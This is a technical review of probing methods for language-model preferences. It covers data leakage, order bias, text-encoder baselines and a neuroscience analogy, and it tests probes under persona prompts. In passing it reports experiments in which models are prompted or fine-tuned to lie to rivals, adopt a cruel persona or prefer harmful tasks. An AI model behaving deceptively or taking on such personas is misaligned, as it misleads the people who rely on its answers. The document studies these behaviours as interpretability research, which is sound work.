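To separate the two effects, let s(A, B) be the score when reply A comes first. The score then has two parts:

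content = ½[s(A, B) − s(B, A)]

order = ½[s(A, B) + s(B, A)].

If a pair scores 1.5 in one order and 1.0 in the other, the content part is 0.25 and the order part is 1.25. The corrected accuracy is the share of pairs whose content part favours the preferred reply.

Kirin's original check missed a constant bias towards the first reply. It found that the scores before and after swapping the replies were strongly negatively correlated (−0.94). But adding a constant to every score doesn't change a correlation, so the check could not have detected this bias.

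The bias also explains why accuracy had seemed to peak early in training.

| Training epoch | Accuracy, preferred reply first | Accuracy, both orders | Average order part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.0% | 63.7% | 0.53 |
| 2 | 94.9% | 64.7% | 1.26 |
| 3 | 88.6% | 65.0% | 0.83 |
| 4 | 67.0% | 65.3% | −0.04 |
| 5 | 63.0% | 65.3% | −0.12 |

The first version reported epoch 2, which had the highest accuracy because it had the largest bias. Choosing the highest-scoring of several results can therefore favour the one with the worst artefact.

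The linear probe's 84.5% came from leakage between training and test data. Each pair had produced two rows, one containing the difference between the replies' activations and the other containing that difference multiplied by −1. Kirin had split the data by row, so the test set contained negated copies of training rows. The probe had no constant term, so negating a row reversed the sign of its score. If the probe had memorised a training row, it therefore classified the negated copy correctly too.

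A second probe, which labelled one reply at a time, had scored 21.75%, far below chance. For about 74% of its test replies, the other reply in the pair was in the training set. The two replies shared a conversation but had opposite labels, so a probe that had memorised the conversation tended to mislabel the test reply. The first version had treated this low score as evidence that the model represents preference only as a comparison between replies. When the data were split so that both replies in a pair were in the same set, the probe scored 54.9%.

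The check is to confirm that no pair has rows on both sides of the split. A collection of tasks needs the same check if it includes paraphrases or several prompts made from one template. Such mistakes are common. In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) found reports of leakage in 17 fields, affecting 294 papers.

The third artefact lowered accuracy. The two conversations in a pair differ only in the final reply, but the software kept only the first 384 tokens. This made the two conversations identical in 615 of the 8,000 held-out pairs, and in another 34 they had been identical from the start. The probe gave all of these pairs a score of exactly zero, which Kirin's second version counted as wrong. That version reported 56.5% for a probe that used activations from all four of the model's passes through its layers. Keeping the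 end of each conversation and counting ties as half correct raised accuracy to 60.6%. The 61.5% comes from the last pass alone. Counting identical inputs before training would have revealed the problem.

### The dispute over action-value neurons

Neuroscientists have had a similar dispute over whether neurons encode action value, the reward an animal expects from an action. Many studies had reported such neurons in the striatum, a deep brain region involved in learning from reward. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018), in *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*, argued that each of these studies had at least one of two flaws.

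In a typical experiment, an animal repeatedly chooses between two actions whose chances of reward change after each block of trials. Researchers estimate the two action values from the animal's choices and rewards, then regress a neuron's activity on both. They count the neuron as an action-value neuron if exactly one of the two coefficients is statistically significant.

Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein applied this method to simulated neurons whose firing rates drifted at random, independently of the task. It classified 42% of them as action-value neurons, when just under 10% would be expected by chance. It also classified 36% of real neurons from a monkey's motor cortex as action-value neurons when they were paired with action values from an unrelated simulation.

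The method fails because firing rates and action values both change slowly. Neighbouring trials are similar, so a session contains far fewer independent observations than the significance test assumes. Two unrelated quantities that drift over the same session will often rise or fall together. Doubling the number of blocks did not reduce the error.

Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein used a better test, which compared each neuron's relation to the action values from its own session with its relation to those from other sessions. In recordings from the basal ganglia, this test identified 3.6% of neurons as action-value neurons, compared with 32% in the standard analysis.

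Shin, Jang and colleagues (2021), in *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values*, replied that the session test can be too strict. In their experiments, the blocks followed a similar pattern in every session, so action values from different sessions were correlated. They first checked on simulated neurons that the session test and three others had the expected rate of false positives, then used all four to reanalyse recordings from eight areas of the rat brain. With the other three tests, they found more action-value neurons than expected by chance in every area except one part of the striatum. They found fewer with the session test, but still more than chance in several areas.

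The reply makes it unlikely that slow drift explains all the reported signals, but it also confirms that the older tests were too lenient. Comparisons with other or simulated sessions have since become more common. For example, *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (2025) uses simulated sessions to test whether neurons encode the side on which a stimulus appeared.

A language model that reads each task in a new context does not drift between tasks. Related tasks can still make the effective sample size smaller than the number of tasks, for example when hundreds of prompts share a template. A researcher can allow for this by resampling whole groups of related tasks when calculating uncertainty. If she measures preferences repeatedly during one long conversation, the activations and the choices may both drift. She can then compare the probe's accuracy on that conversation's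 choices with its accuracy on choices from other conversations, as in the session test.

The second flaw is that the standard method can mistake neurons that encode the probability of choosing an action for action-value neurons. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein simulated an animal that learned which action to choose without calculating action values, and the method classified 38% of its choice-probability neurons as action-value neurons. Choice probability is related to both action values, but noise often makes one of these relations nonsignificant, and the method then treats it as absent.

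One proposed test regresses a neuron's activity on the sum and the difference of the two reward probabilities. A neuron that encodes one action's value should follow both, while a choice neuron should follow only the difference. In simulations, only 5% of choice neurons passed this test. When Shin and colleagues examined real neurons, many followed the sum of the action values, others followed the difference, and some followed both. Their evidence that the brain areas they studied carry signals related to value is therefore stronger than their evidence for neurons dedicated to the value of a single action.

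The same ambiguity arises if a researcher trains a probe on activations from a prompt that offers two tasks, because those activations may already encode the model's choice. A direction that encodes this choice will correlate positively with one task's utility and negatively with the other's. Regressing the direction's score on the sum and difference of the utilities would help distinguish the two cases. The single-task prompts of Gilg and colleagues avoid this problem.

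## How much prediction remains, and whether it lies in one direction

Kirin's corrected linear probe picks the reply that a person preferred in 61.5% of held-out pairs, but some of that accuracy could come from length. Kirin therefore tried three simple rules on the same 8,000 pairs. Picking the longer reply was right 51.8% of the time. Picking the reply with the larger activation norm (the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates) was right 52.9% of the time, as was a logistic regression on the differences in length and norm. The probe is 8.6 percentage points more accurate than that regression (95% interval 7.2 to 10.1).

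This gain does not measure the probe's accuracy after controlling for length. Kirin writes that the comparisons with simple rules "do not measure how much the readouts rely on length in other ways". Measuring that would take pairs of equal length, or a regression that includes length. Controlling for length matters because it can strongly influence a trained model's scores even when it only weakly predicts the labels, as Singhal and colleagues found with reward models. A probe could also use an interaction that a simple length rule would miss, such as people liking long advice but short greetings. Since Kirin published the output for every pair, other researchers could check the probe's accuracy on pairs of nearly equal length.

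Testing a shortcut rule also requires enough data. The first version of the paper found that people preferred the larger-norm reply in only 43% of 500 pairs. On the full test set of 8,552 pairs, the figure was 52.3%, so the smaller sample gave the wrong direction for the effect.

The two replies in each of these pairs answer the same conversation, so differences in how much people like various topics can't improve the probe's predictions much. Topic can help a lot more when a probe compares two unrelated tasks, so it is the main worry for studies of a model's own choices.

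### Prediction of the models' own choices

Gilg and colleagues tested their probes on new tasks, both from topics in the training data and from topics outside it. The last column gives the square of each correlation.

| Model | New tasks, familiar topics | New topics | Variance predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | r = 0.867 | r = 0.834 | 75%, then 70% |
| Qwen-3.5-122B | r = 0.943 | r = 0.872 | 89%, then 76% |

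Qwen's probe is more accurate in both tests but loses more accuracy on new topics, so more of its accuracy depends on having been trained on the same topic.

Noise in the measured utilities limits how high these correlations can be. An early post on the same project, *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, remeasured Gemma's utilities in three more runs, and the new utilities correlated at 0.94 with the originals. If the runs have independent errors, a perfect measure of Gemma's stable preferences would correlate at about √0.94 ≈ 0.97 with the measured utilities. The post's probe reached 0.86. It picked the winner in 77% of pairs, while even the fitted utilities picked it in only about 87%.

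### How the baseline changes the result

A correlation of 0.86 doesn't rule out shortcuts, because a good description of a task might predict the model's choices nearly as well. The early post therefore compared three probes for the chat model's utilities, each tested on topics it had not seen. The probe on the chat model's activations had a correlation of 0.82. The probe on the activations of pretrained Gemma, the same model before chat training, had a correlation of 0.63. The third probe, a text-encoder baseline, was trained on the output of all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small separate model that turns text into vectors. Its correlation was 0.35.

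A reader objected that an encoder with 22 million parameters was too small to fairly test what a task description can predict, and suggested Qwen3-Embedding-8B, which has several hundred times as many. When the post's author tried it, it performed almost as well as the pretrained model.

The stronger baseline roughly halves the apparent gain.

| Baseline | Correlation on new topics | Variance predicted | Gain of the chat-model probe | Partial correlation of the probe, at least |
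|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM encoder | 0.35 | 12% | 55 points | 0.79 |
| Pretrained Gemma | 0.63 | 40% | 28 points | 0.68 |

The last column follows from the others. A regression on the baseline's prediction and the probe's score together explains at least as much variance as the score alone, which is 0.82² = 0.67. If b is the baseline's correlation, the squared partial correlation of the score, controlling for the baseline's prediction, is therefore at least

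(0.82² − b²) / (1 − b²),

provided that both correlations come from the same tasks. So the chat-model probe keeps a good deal of predictive power even against pretrained Gemma.

Some of that may come from a difference in method. The post used activations from the token that opens the model's turn for the chat model, and from the last token of the prompt for the pretrained model. Chat training might teach a model to gather information about a task at the turn boundary, which would make that information easier to read there. The gap between the two models was widest on harmful requests, security and legal questions, sensitive creative writing, maths and coding, which the post describes as areas that developers concentrate on after pretraining. Either a change in the model's preferences or better representations of harmfulness or difficulty would explain this pattern.

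The pretrained model may also be too strong a baseline. The post suggests that pretraining could already teach a model to represent the values of the character it is voicing. Controlling for the pretrained activations would then remove real preference signal. The post also suggests that pretrained models learn complex descriptive features that happen to track value, as "this action leads to food" would for an animal. The correlation of 0.63 is compatible with both explanations.

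Gilg and colleagues use the stronger encoder. They plot its scores without printing the values, but state that both models' probes beat it on correlation and pairwise accuracy, and that the gap widens on new topics. By the same argument as before, the models' probes must use something that the linear probe on the encoder misses.

That something could be style, because developers train encoders mostly for tasks such as search, which reward placing texts on the same topic close together. *STEB* (2026), a benchmark of how well encoders capture writing style, found that general-purpose encoders consistently fail at stylistic tasks. Qwen3-Embedding-8B ranked poorly on it despite being among the top five on MTEB, a standard benchmark for encoders. A probe trained on the encoder's vectors might still recover some style, but beating that probe is weak evidence against a shortcut based on tone or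 phrasing. Adding the measured length, formatting and tone of each task to the encoder's vector would make the baseline stricter with little extra work.

The encoder is weaker at only some tasks. Gilg and colleagues found that at the end of the user's turn, where they had trained Gemma's probe, the encoder separated harmful requests from their benign rewrites better than the preference probe did. It was also competitive at separating true statements from false ones. They acknowledge that the encoder probe may itself be partly evaluative, since they trained it on the same utilities.

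Early layers provide another baseline. On held-out tasks, a probe at layer 2 of Gemma's 62 layers reaches a correlation of about 0.6, compared with 0.825 at layer 32. Squaring these gives 36% and 68% of the variance, so layer 2 provides about half of what the best layers predict. Accuracy rises smoothly after layer 2, with no layer at which an evaluation seems to appear. Much of the early accuracy probably comes from simple features of the wording, although the layer-2 probe can't show which ones.

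The reader who proposed the stronger encoder also suggested training a probe on one model's activations to predict another model's choices. If a model's own activations predicted its choices better than an equally capable model's activations did, a good representation of the text alone would not explain the difference. The post's author was cautious about this because models tend to have similar preferences, so the second model's activations could predict the choices by encoding its own preferences. The test would work best on two models with clearly different preferences.

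### What holding out a topic controls

To test a probe on new topics, Gilg and colleagues train it on 13 of their 14 topics, apply it to the remaining one, and repeat this for each topic. A probe that had only memorised which topics the model likes or dislikes, such as maths or fraud, would have no basis for predicting preferences on the topic left out. The small drop for Gemma, from 0.867 to 0.834, therefore shows that its probe relies mostly on features that several topics share.

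Holding out topics removes shortcuts that work in only one topic, but it doesn't remove shortcuts such as length that can work in all of them. If a model favours short tasks in every topic, a probe that learned to track length from stories and coding questions will predict the model's choices among maths problems just as well. The same goes for tone, formatting and whether a prompt is phrased as an instruction.

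Topics also overlap. When fiction is left out, the probe can still learn much of what it needs for stories from the "sensitive creative" tasks in the training set. Gilg and colleagues also found that two language models agreed on the main label for 88.2% of 2,822 tasks, so some tasks that belong to the excluded topic have probably stayed in the training set under another label.

Gilg and colleagues combine the predictions for all 14 topics before calculating the correlation, so the result includes differences between topics and may hide poor ranking within them. Suppose that differences between topic averages made up 70% of the variance in utility. A probe that predicted the average of each new topic correctly but could not rank tasks within it would still reach a correlation of √0.70 ≈ 0.84. It might predict the average for harmful requests correctly, for example, because they resemble the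 security questions in its training data. Averaging the 14 separate correlations would show how well the probe ranks tasks within a topic that was left out of its training data.

Even the size of the drop can be misleading. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* repeats the experiment on GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, and reports that the probe predicted utilities for safety topics better when it had not trained on them. The model refused about a third of the tasks in some of these topics, which probably made their utilities so noisy that training on them worsened the probe's predictions.

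### The regression that is missing

The source dataset is an obvious control. Gilg and colleagues record the source of every task and describe it as "used as a confound in residualisation". However, neither their paper nor the early post reports a correlation residualised for source, length or sentiment. Kazei and Balp-Straffon and colleagues compare probes with measured text features for refusals and conflicting instructions, but not for preferences between tasks. It is unclear whether anyone has published a residualised result for a model's own task choices.

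If the probe's score added nothing to the controls, the controls alone would explain as much of the variance in utility as the controls and the score together, and so at least as much as the score alone. For Gemma, the published correlations imply that the score alone explains 75%, so length, sentiment and source would have to explain at least that much. Length and sentiment seem unlikely to do so, though source might contribute a lot.

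A partial result is more likely. If a single combined shortcut correlated at 0.8 with both the score and utility, Gemma's partial correlation would be

(0.867 − 0.8 × 0.8) / (1 − 0.8²) = 0.63.

This is still substantial, but controlling for measured features has limits. Unmeasured features, errors in the sentiment labels and interactions between features could all contribute to the 0.63.

### Many directions with nearly the same scores

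Gilg and colleagues claim that a direction predicting preference exists, but not that it is the only one. To look for others, they applied iterative projection to Gemma's activations, removing one probe's direction at a time. The correlation between the probes' predictions and the model's preferences barely fell on familiar topics, however many directions they removed, but collapsed on new topics after the first removal. For the new topics, they computed the correlation within each of 13 topics and averaged the results, so differences between topic averages can't explain the collapse. They conclude that the original direction carries the part of the signal that generalises, and that the later directions encode topic-specific confounds.

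The result for familiar topics is what we would expect from correlated activations. Suppose two coordinates, x₁ and x₂, each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.70 with utility, and their correlation with each other is 0.95. Several quite different directions then predict utility about equally well.

| Weights | Correlation with utility | Cosine with (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 0.70 | 1 |
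| (1, 0) | 0.70 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| (2, −1) | 0.64 | −0.45 |

The weights (0, 1) and (2, −1) point in partly opposite directions, yet both predict utility. If a researcher removed the best direction, (1, 1), x₁ − x₂ would remain, but it predicts nothing in this example. With thousands of correlated coordinates, however, a new probe can generally rebuild almost the same score from many other combinations of them.

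One can calculate how similar the scores must be. The errors of the best linear prediction are uncorrelated with every linear score, since otherwise adding a little of that score would improve the prediction. Any correlation between another score and utility must therefore come through the best prediction:

correlation of the two scores = (other score's correlation with utility) / (best score's correlation with utility).

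If a new direction reached 0.85 where the best one reached 0.87, their scores would correlate at about 0.98, even if the cosine between the directions were zero. The formula is exact for least squares and approximate for a ridge probe. It implies that the later directions in Gilg and colleagues' experiment give nearly the same scores as the original one on familiar topics. The later directions probably recover the same prediction in different ways and add little separate information about preference.

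These scores can diverge on new topics. Suppose x₁ tracks how much the model favours a task and x₂ tracks whether the task has a definite answer. The two may be correlated in maths and coding, so that either one predicts utility, but not in fiction, where only x₁ does. x₂'s failure there fits the conclusion that the later directions are topic-specific confounds. But x₂ could also fail because it contains preference mixed with another feature, which the probe had learned to cancel using patterns that hold only in the training topics.

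Another test gives some support to the second possibility. Gilg and colleagues scored tasks under about 20 prompts that gave Gemma different personas, and compared the scores with each persona's own utilities. The direction found after one removal did almost as well as the original, with a median correlation of 0.55 against 0.58. A direction that encoded only fixed topic-specific confounds would be unlikely to do that across so many personas. The direction found after two removals averaged about 0.50 for personas with positive interests, but only 0.16 for those whose prompts reversed Gemma's usual preferences. Gilg and colleagues conclude that describing how preferences shift between personas takes at least two dimensions.

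The amount of data also limits how precisely any probe can locate a direction. Gemma's activations have more coordinates than there are training tasks, so the weights could change in at least 1,376 dimensions without altering any training score. The ridge penalty sets the weights in those dimensions to zero, which gives a unique answer for a given penalty strength but does not show which direction the model uses. Accuracy is little help in choosing the strength, since validation correlations were 0.865, 0.870 and 0.862 for penalties that differed by a factor of more than 20.

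### Comparing directions by their scores

Changing the data also moves the direction. When Gilg and colleagues refitted it with one source dataset left out at a time, its cosine with the original direction was 0.959 without BailBench, 0.83 without WildChat, 0.80 without STRESS-TEST, 0.75 without MATH and 0.705 without Alpaca. Even at the lowest cosine, an angle of 45 degrees, the new direction's scores could still agree closely with the old ones. Part of the shift also came from the utilities, which changed slightly when refitted on fewer comparisons.

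Probes trained on Gemma's default assistant and six personas had an average cosine of only 0.09 with one another, and the highest was 0.31. Yet a probe trained on one persona predicted another's utilities with an average correlation of about 0.44. Gilg and colleagues warn against treating the low cosines as evidence of different underlying features, because many sets of weights can extract the same information from correlated activations.

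High cosines are easier to interpret. From about layer 26 onwards, probes trained at different layers of Gemma have cosines of at least 0.5 with one another, and at least 0.8 between neighbouring layers. A probe trained at one of these layers also predicts utility well from the activations of another. Some agreement is expected because later layers inherit most of the residual stream from earlier ones, but the agreement still makes it less likely that the direction is an accident of fitting a single layer.

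The direction found depends on the fitting method, even when the data stay the same. For the "pro-human" direction in Steering Arena, Padia compared the logistic probe with the difference between the average activations of the better and worse responses, and with linear discriminant analysis, which also adjusts for correlations between coordinates. The directions from these two methods had cosines of only 0.40 to 0.44 with the logistic probe's, though this is far above the 0.014 typical of random directions. Padia concluded that the data support a family of separating directions, not a unique axis.

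Some disagreement between the directions that different methods find would remain even with unlimited data. A difference of averages points along the cross-covariance vector, while discriminant analysis gives the weights of a least-squares probe, and these coincide only in special cases. Limited data increases the disagreement. Padia's 135 pairs supply 270 activations in 5,120 dimensions, so at least 4,850 dimensions have no effect on the training scores.

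If controlling for length turns a preference probe by 60 degrees, the original probe may have relied heavily on length, or the regression may have picked another direction that gives nearly the same scores. The cosine between the two probes doesn't distinguish these cases. Researchers could tell them apart by correlating the old and new probes' scores on held-out tasks, then checking how much each set of scores still varies with length.

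A single direction can also miss nonlinear information. Using the human labels, Kirin trained a linear probe and a small neural network on the same 512 combinations of coordinates. Both scored each reply separately. The linear probe picked the preferred reply in 62.5% of pairs and the network in 64.9%, a difference of 2.3 points when calculated from unrounded figures (95% interval 1.5 to 3.1). Gilg and colleagues tested only linear probes, so their correlations may understate how much Gemma's activations reveal about its choices.

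## Whether the score follows a change of preference

A researcher can keep a task's text fixed, change the context so that the model's choice changes, and check whether the score changes with it. This controls for every feature of the task, including those that a regression leaves out because nobody has measured them. For example, a request for a comic birthday speech has the same length, topic and cheerfulness whether or not the model has just read "You hate birthdays", so none of these can explain a drop in its score.

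### What a fixed task controls

The score of a task t in a context c can be split into three parts:

score(t, c) = d(t) + k(c) + g(t, c).

The first part, d(t), depends only on the task. The second, k(c), is the effect the context has on every task, as when a hostile prompt makes the whole message gloomier. The third, g(t, c), is specific to the combination of task and context. Comparing the same task in two contexts removes d(t), and subtracting the average change for unrelated tasks removes k(c). If "You hate birthdays" lowers the score of the speech by 1.5 and the scores of unrelated tasks by an average of 0.3, the combination accounts for the remaining 1.2.

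The term g(t, c) includes both preference and some descriptive features. The model's activations on the task depend on the text before it, so they may record that the topic has already come up or that someone has said something unkind about it. Gilg and colleagues acknowledge that their tests do not hold every descriptive feature of the context fixed. Gemma has no separate place for system instructions, so the added text is part of the same message as the task.

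The probe also has to stay fixed. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) told Llama-3.1-8B a secret bit and instructed it to report the bit truthfully to allies and falsely to rivals. Jayabahu then tested whether probes trained on ally conversations could recover the true bit in rival conversations. Retraining the probe for each of 14 versions of the instructions gave AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000, but a single frozen probe stayed between 0.875 and 1.000. Most of the apparent variation between instructions therefore came from retraining. The tests of stated likes and dislikes below avoid this problem by using one probe, trained on Gemma without any added prompt.

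### Stated likes and dislikes

*Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* describes the simplest test. It uses eight topics that the probe was not trained on, such as cats, gardening and rainy weather, with six new tasks on each. For each topic, one prompt states a liking and another states a dislike. For every task, the post compares the change in the probability that Gemma picks it with the change in its score. The two changes correlated at 0.95 on tasks about the topic in the prompt, and at 0.65 over all tasks.

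The figure of 0.95 is easier to reach than it looks, because half the prompts raise the probability of a choice and half lower it. If the changes in probability clustered around +0.4 and −0.4, with a standard deviation of 0.13 within each cluster, a score that registered only whether the prompt raised or lowered that probability would also reach 0.95.

A harder test refits the utilities under each prompt. The new utilities had a correlation of only 0.11 with the original ones, yet the frozen probe predicted them at 0.63 and ranked 66% of pairs correctly. A score that ignored the prompts could hardly have done this. If an unchanged score has a correlation of a with the old utilities, and the old and new utilities have a correlation of b, the score's correlation with the new ones can be at most

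ab + √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)).

With a = 0.86, the probe's usual accuracy, and b = 0.11, the limit is 0.60. If the usual accuracy holds for these tasks, the scores must have changed in the direction of the new preferences.

The next tests set two preferences against each other. In the first version, Gemma, which ordinarily likes maths, received a prompt such as "You hate cheese" before a maths problem about cheese. The changes in score and choice correlated at 0.86 on the targeted tasks. In the second version, one prompt expressed love of cheese and boredom with maths, and a paired prompt reversed the two attitudes. The correlation was 0.88 across 48 such conditions.

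The paired prompts are a better control than the simple ones because both prompts in a pair name the same two topics and express one like and one dislike. The overall tone and the topics mentioned are therefore nearly constant, so the score can follow the choices only if it depends on which attitude goes with which topic.

The smallest change was to one sentence in a ten-sentence biography. Version A gave the character an interest, version B replaced it with an unrelated interest, and version C replaced it with a dislike of the original one. The post compares A with C for 20 interests and two base characters, using 50 tasks in each comparison. The probe ranked the matching task first in 36 of the 40 comparisons and second, behind a similar task, in the other four. Random ranking would put it first in fewer than one of the 40 on average. General features of the biography cannot account for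 this result, because the other nine sentences were identical. However, the sentence that changed still described the topic favourably or unfavourably.

### The evil persona

Gilg and colleagues also tested what happens to the score when preferences between whole classes of task reverse. They used their 500 pairs of harmful requests and benign rewrites, and followed each request with a reply that fulfilled it, presented as the model's own. They read the probe at the token that closes the reply. In one condition, a prompt told Gemma it was Damien Kross, a character who enjoys cruelty and finds constructive work disgusting. The table gives the harmful request's score minus the benign one's, averaged over the pairs.

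| Probe | Default assistant | Evil persona | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma's activations | −4.52 | +1.15 | 5.67 |
| Text encoder | −3.23 | −1.01 | 2.22 |

The encoder received the same conversations, including the persona prompt, but its score was still higher for the benign tasks. Gilg and colleagues conclude that descriptive features are not enough to produce the flip.

That conclusion is too strong. The encoder's gap shrank by more than two thirds, so a general description of the conversation is enough to produce much of the change. In another test, where the prompt told the model to lie, the encoder's scores for true and false statements changed places. Gilg and colleagues take this to mean that the encoder is a strong baseline, which makes its failure to reverse on harmful requests more informative. But it also shows that scores can reverse when they come from a separate model's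 representation of the text. An encoder that represented the relation between a character and a request more fully might reverse on harmful requests too.

The scores also reverse in fewer cases than the main figures suggest. At the end of the user's message, where Gemma's probe was trained, the evil persona brought the harmful and benign scores closer together but did not reverse their order. The same happened on Qwen at both positions. A different persona, an AI called Aura that believes it has experiences, narrowed the gap in every case without reversing it. Some of the narrowing under the evil persona may therefore come from persona prompts in general.

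Results for truth and politics also vary by model. Without a persona, Gemma's probe scored true statements above false ones by 1.9 standard deviations at the end of the user's message. A prompt describing a compulsive liar changed this difference to −1.84. The shifts were smaller on Qwen. Democrat or Republican persona prompts reversed Qwen's scores for partisan statements. On Gemma, the Democrat prompt produced a large gap in these scores and the Republican prompt produced almost none.

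### Scores for truth and ethics flip too

A preference score should change when a persona changes the model's preferences, but a score for factual truth should not, since the facts remain the same. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* that a truth score can change too. They trained a classifier on Gemma-3-27B to separate true from false answers to yes-or-no questions. After they told the model that it was "opposite day" and gave two examples of reversed answers, false answers scored above true ones. An ethics direction reversed in the same way.

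Lampinen and colleagues then added opposite-day examples to the training data to find a factuality direction that this prompt would not disturb. Scores along the new direction stayed fairly stable for basic science questions. But after a replayed conversation in which the model discussed its own consciousness, the scores for answers to questions on that subject reversed. When two copies of a model argued in the text over whether they were conscious, the scores switched back and forth with the speaker.

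*A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models* (Lu, Song and Wang, 2025) describes a valence-assent axis that encodes both how good something is and whether the model agrees with a claim, so preference and truth scores may move together. A direction of this kind would score whatever the current character endorses, including the tasks a persona chooses and its false statements, which matches the results of Gilg and colleagues. The persona flip is therefore good evidence that the score depends on the role, but weaker evidence that it measures preference specifically.

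### Transfer between personas

Gilg and colleagues measured a separate set of utilities for each of six personas, including the evil one, a mathematician and a slacker. They then applied the probe trained on the default assistant to activations recorded under each persona prompt. The evil persona's utilities correlate at −0.146 with the default assistant's utilities, but at +0.243 with the probe's scores under the evil persona prompt.

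A score that the persona prompt left unchanged could in principle reach this figure, since the formula above gives a limit of 0.37 for a = 0.867 and b = −0.146. However, the score's partial correlation with the evil persona's utilities, controlling for the assistant's, would have to be 0.75. This seems unlikely, because the probe's errors would have to resemble the evil persona's preferences very closely. Scoring the same tasks without the persona prompt would settle whether the prompt changes the score, because an unchanged score would predict the evil persona's utilities equally well without it.

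In all 42 ordered pairs of the seven personas, including the default assistant, a probe trained on one persona and applied to the other gave scores that correlated more strongly with the active persona's utilities than the training persona's utilities did. But the scores only partly followed the active persona. In the 30 pairs without the assistant, their average correlation was 0.43 with the active persona's utilities and 0.67 with the training persona's. The probe seems to pick up both something that changes with the persona and something tied to the tasks, such as a fixed liking for certain topics.

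The result for the evil persona also depends on the experimental setup. The early post used the Damien Kross character with a different set of tasks and a different token position, and found a correlation of −0.16. A probe trained on a milder villain predicted the same character's utilities with a correlation of 0.68.

Training on several personas reduces the part of the score that stays fixed when the persona changes. When the number of training tasks was held at 2,000, average transfer rose from 0.49 with one training persona to 0.71 with four. This makes sense, because a topic that one persona likes and another dislikes no longer predicts utility, so the probe has to use features that change with the persona.

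Transfer nearly vanished when the persona came from fine-tuning. Gilg and colleagues trained Qwen on 1,485 examples to make it a sadist, after which it picked the harmful task in 78% of pairs. The default assistant's probe had a correlation of −0.10 with the sadist's utilities, and the sadist's probe had a correlation of +0.05 with the assistant's. Each probe worked well on its own version of the model, with correlations of 0.94 and 0.71. Fine-tuning may have created a partly separate representation of preference, or moved the old one to another direction. The usual correlations of 0.4 to 0.7 for prompted personas come from Gemma, so the difference between the models may also contribute to the weaker transfer.

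The abstract of the paper's first version called the preference representation "largely shared across personas", a phrase that also appears in the conference abstract by Gilg and colleagues. The revised paper concludes more modestly that some preference information transfers across prompted personas and that transfer to fine-tuned ones has limits.

### Is the score tracking compliance?

"You hate cheese" is both a description and an instruction. A model that follows it will avoid cheese tasks, and the probe may detect which tasks the prompt tells the model to avoid. The score would then follow the model's choices without representing any liking or dislike behind them.

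Jayabahu's experiment shows why training data from one kind of context cannot settle this. The true bit and the answer that the instructions require are always the same in ally conversations and opposite in rival conversations, so labels from ally conversations alone fit both. In a version of Gemma-2-9B trained to lie to rivals, the ally-trained probe had an AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit on rival conversations, and therefore 0.994 for the required answer. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation reached 1.000 for the true bit, although it had about twice as many examples.

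The score could track what the model favours or what its role prescribes. These largely agree when the model is the default assistant, and they still agree when a prompt changes the role and the model goes along with it. A successful persona prompt therefore cannot show which of the two the score tracks.

Some results count against a simple compliance explanation. The probe predicts the default assistant's choices even though the prompt states no preference to obey. The prompts used for scoring also contain only one task each, so the model has no choice to make in obedience to a stated preference. Gilg and colleagues also found that probes transfer between versions of Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned to have different characters, though the sadist result shows that this transfer isn't reliable.

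The score could still reflect compliance with a learned role. Chat training teaches a model how an assistant should behave, and the probe could be measuring whether a task suits that role. Gilg and colleagues, who attribute preferences to personas, come close to saying that a model's preferences are those of the role it plays. Even if that is right, it matters whether the score depends on what the prompt demands or on how the model weighs the task, because the two can differ when the model disobeys.

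Gemma does sometimes disobey its prompt. When asked under the evil prompt what makes a meaningful life, it refused to play the character and praised empathy. A researcher could collect prompts that fail to change the model's choices and check the scores under those prompts. If harmful tasks scored higher even though the model still avoided them, the score would be tracking the prompt. She could also write prompts in which what the model is told it likes conflicts with what it is told to do, such as "You love cheese, but today you must choose the other task."

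### Mentioning a topic without changing the preference

Relevance could explain part of the rise in the score of cheese tasks after "You love cheese". This explanation is simpler than a change of preference, since the probe might score a task higher whenever it connects with something earlier in the message. But relevance alone cannot explain the results, because "You hate cheese" would then also raise the score, and that prompt lowers it.

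Let m be the effect of mentioning the topic and v the effect of the stated attitude. If liking and dislike have equal and opposite effects, the score changes by m + v after "love" and by m − v after "hate". Half the difference between the two changes is v, and their average is m. For example, if the score rises by 1.2 after "love" and falls by 0.8 after "hate", then v = 1.0 and m = 0.2. The comparison of biographies A and C uses only the difference, so m cancels. The cancellation is only approximate if the score has less room to rise than to fall. The early post reports that Gemma's choices hit such a ceiling because Gemma already strongly preferred some of the target tasks.

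The researcher can measure m directly with a neutral mention of the topic. The biography could say "Your neighbour runs a cheese shop", which names the topic without giving the character an attitude to it. The researcher would first have to confirm that the sentence leaves the model's choices almost unchanged, with a confidence interval narrow enough to exclude a meaningful shift. If the score also stays the same, relevance is not driving it. Version B can't serve as the neutral mention because it replaces the target interest with another topic. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) includes a comparable baseline for truth, with neutral instructions alongside truthful and deceptive ones.

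A further control could include the attitude but not the role. The prompt might contain a story about a man who loathes cheese, without asking the model to be him. Lampinen and colleagues made a similar comparison for factuality. The scores shifted much less after the model had apparently written a story about a conscious language model than after a conversation in which it took that role itself. If a preference score fell after the cheese story while the model's choices stayed the same, the score would be measuring hostile words about cheese.

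### Changing preference while the text stays the same

Changing preference through training avoids the problem of context text. In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) used conversations in which an assistant guesses a hidden rule from positive and negative feedback. Their direction is the average difference between Qwen3-8B's activations just after and just before a paragraph satisfies the rule. They then used direct preference optimisation, which makes chosen answers more likely than rejected ones, to train 50 copies of the model, each to pick one particular word from lists.

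The preferred word scored highest among the options in 21% of trials before training and in 36.2% afterwards. Its score also rose in ordinary sentences containing the word, by about 25 times as much as the scores of 49 control words. The prompts were the same before and after training, so the wording of the option or the context cannot explain the increase.

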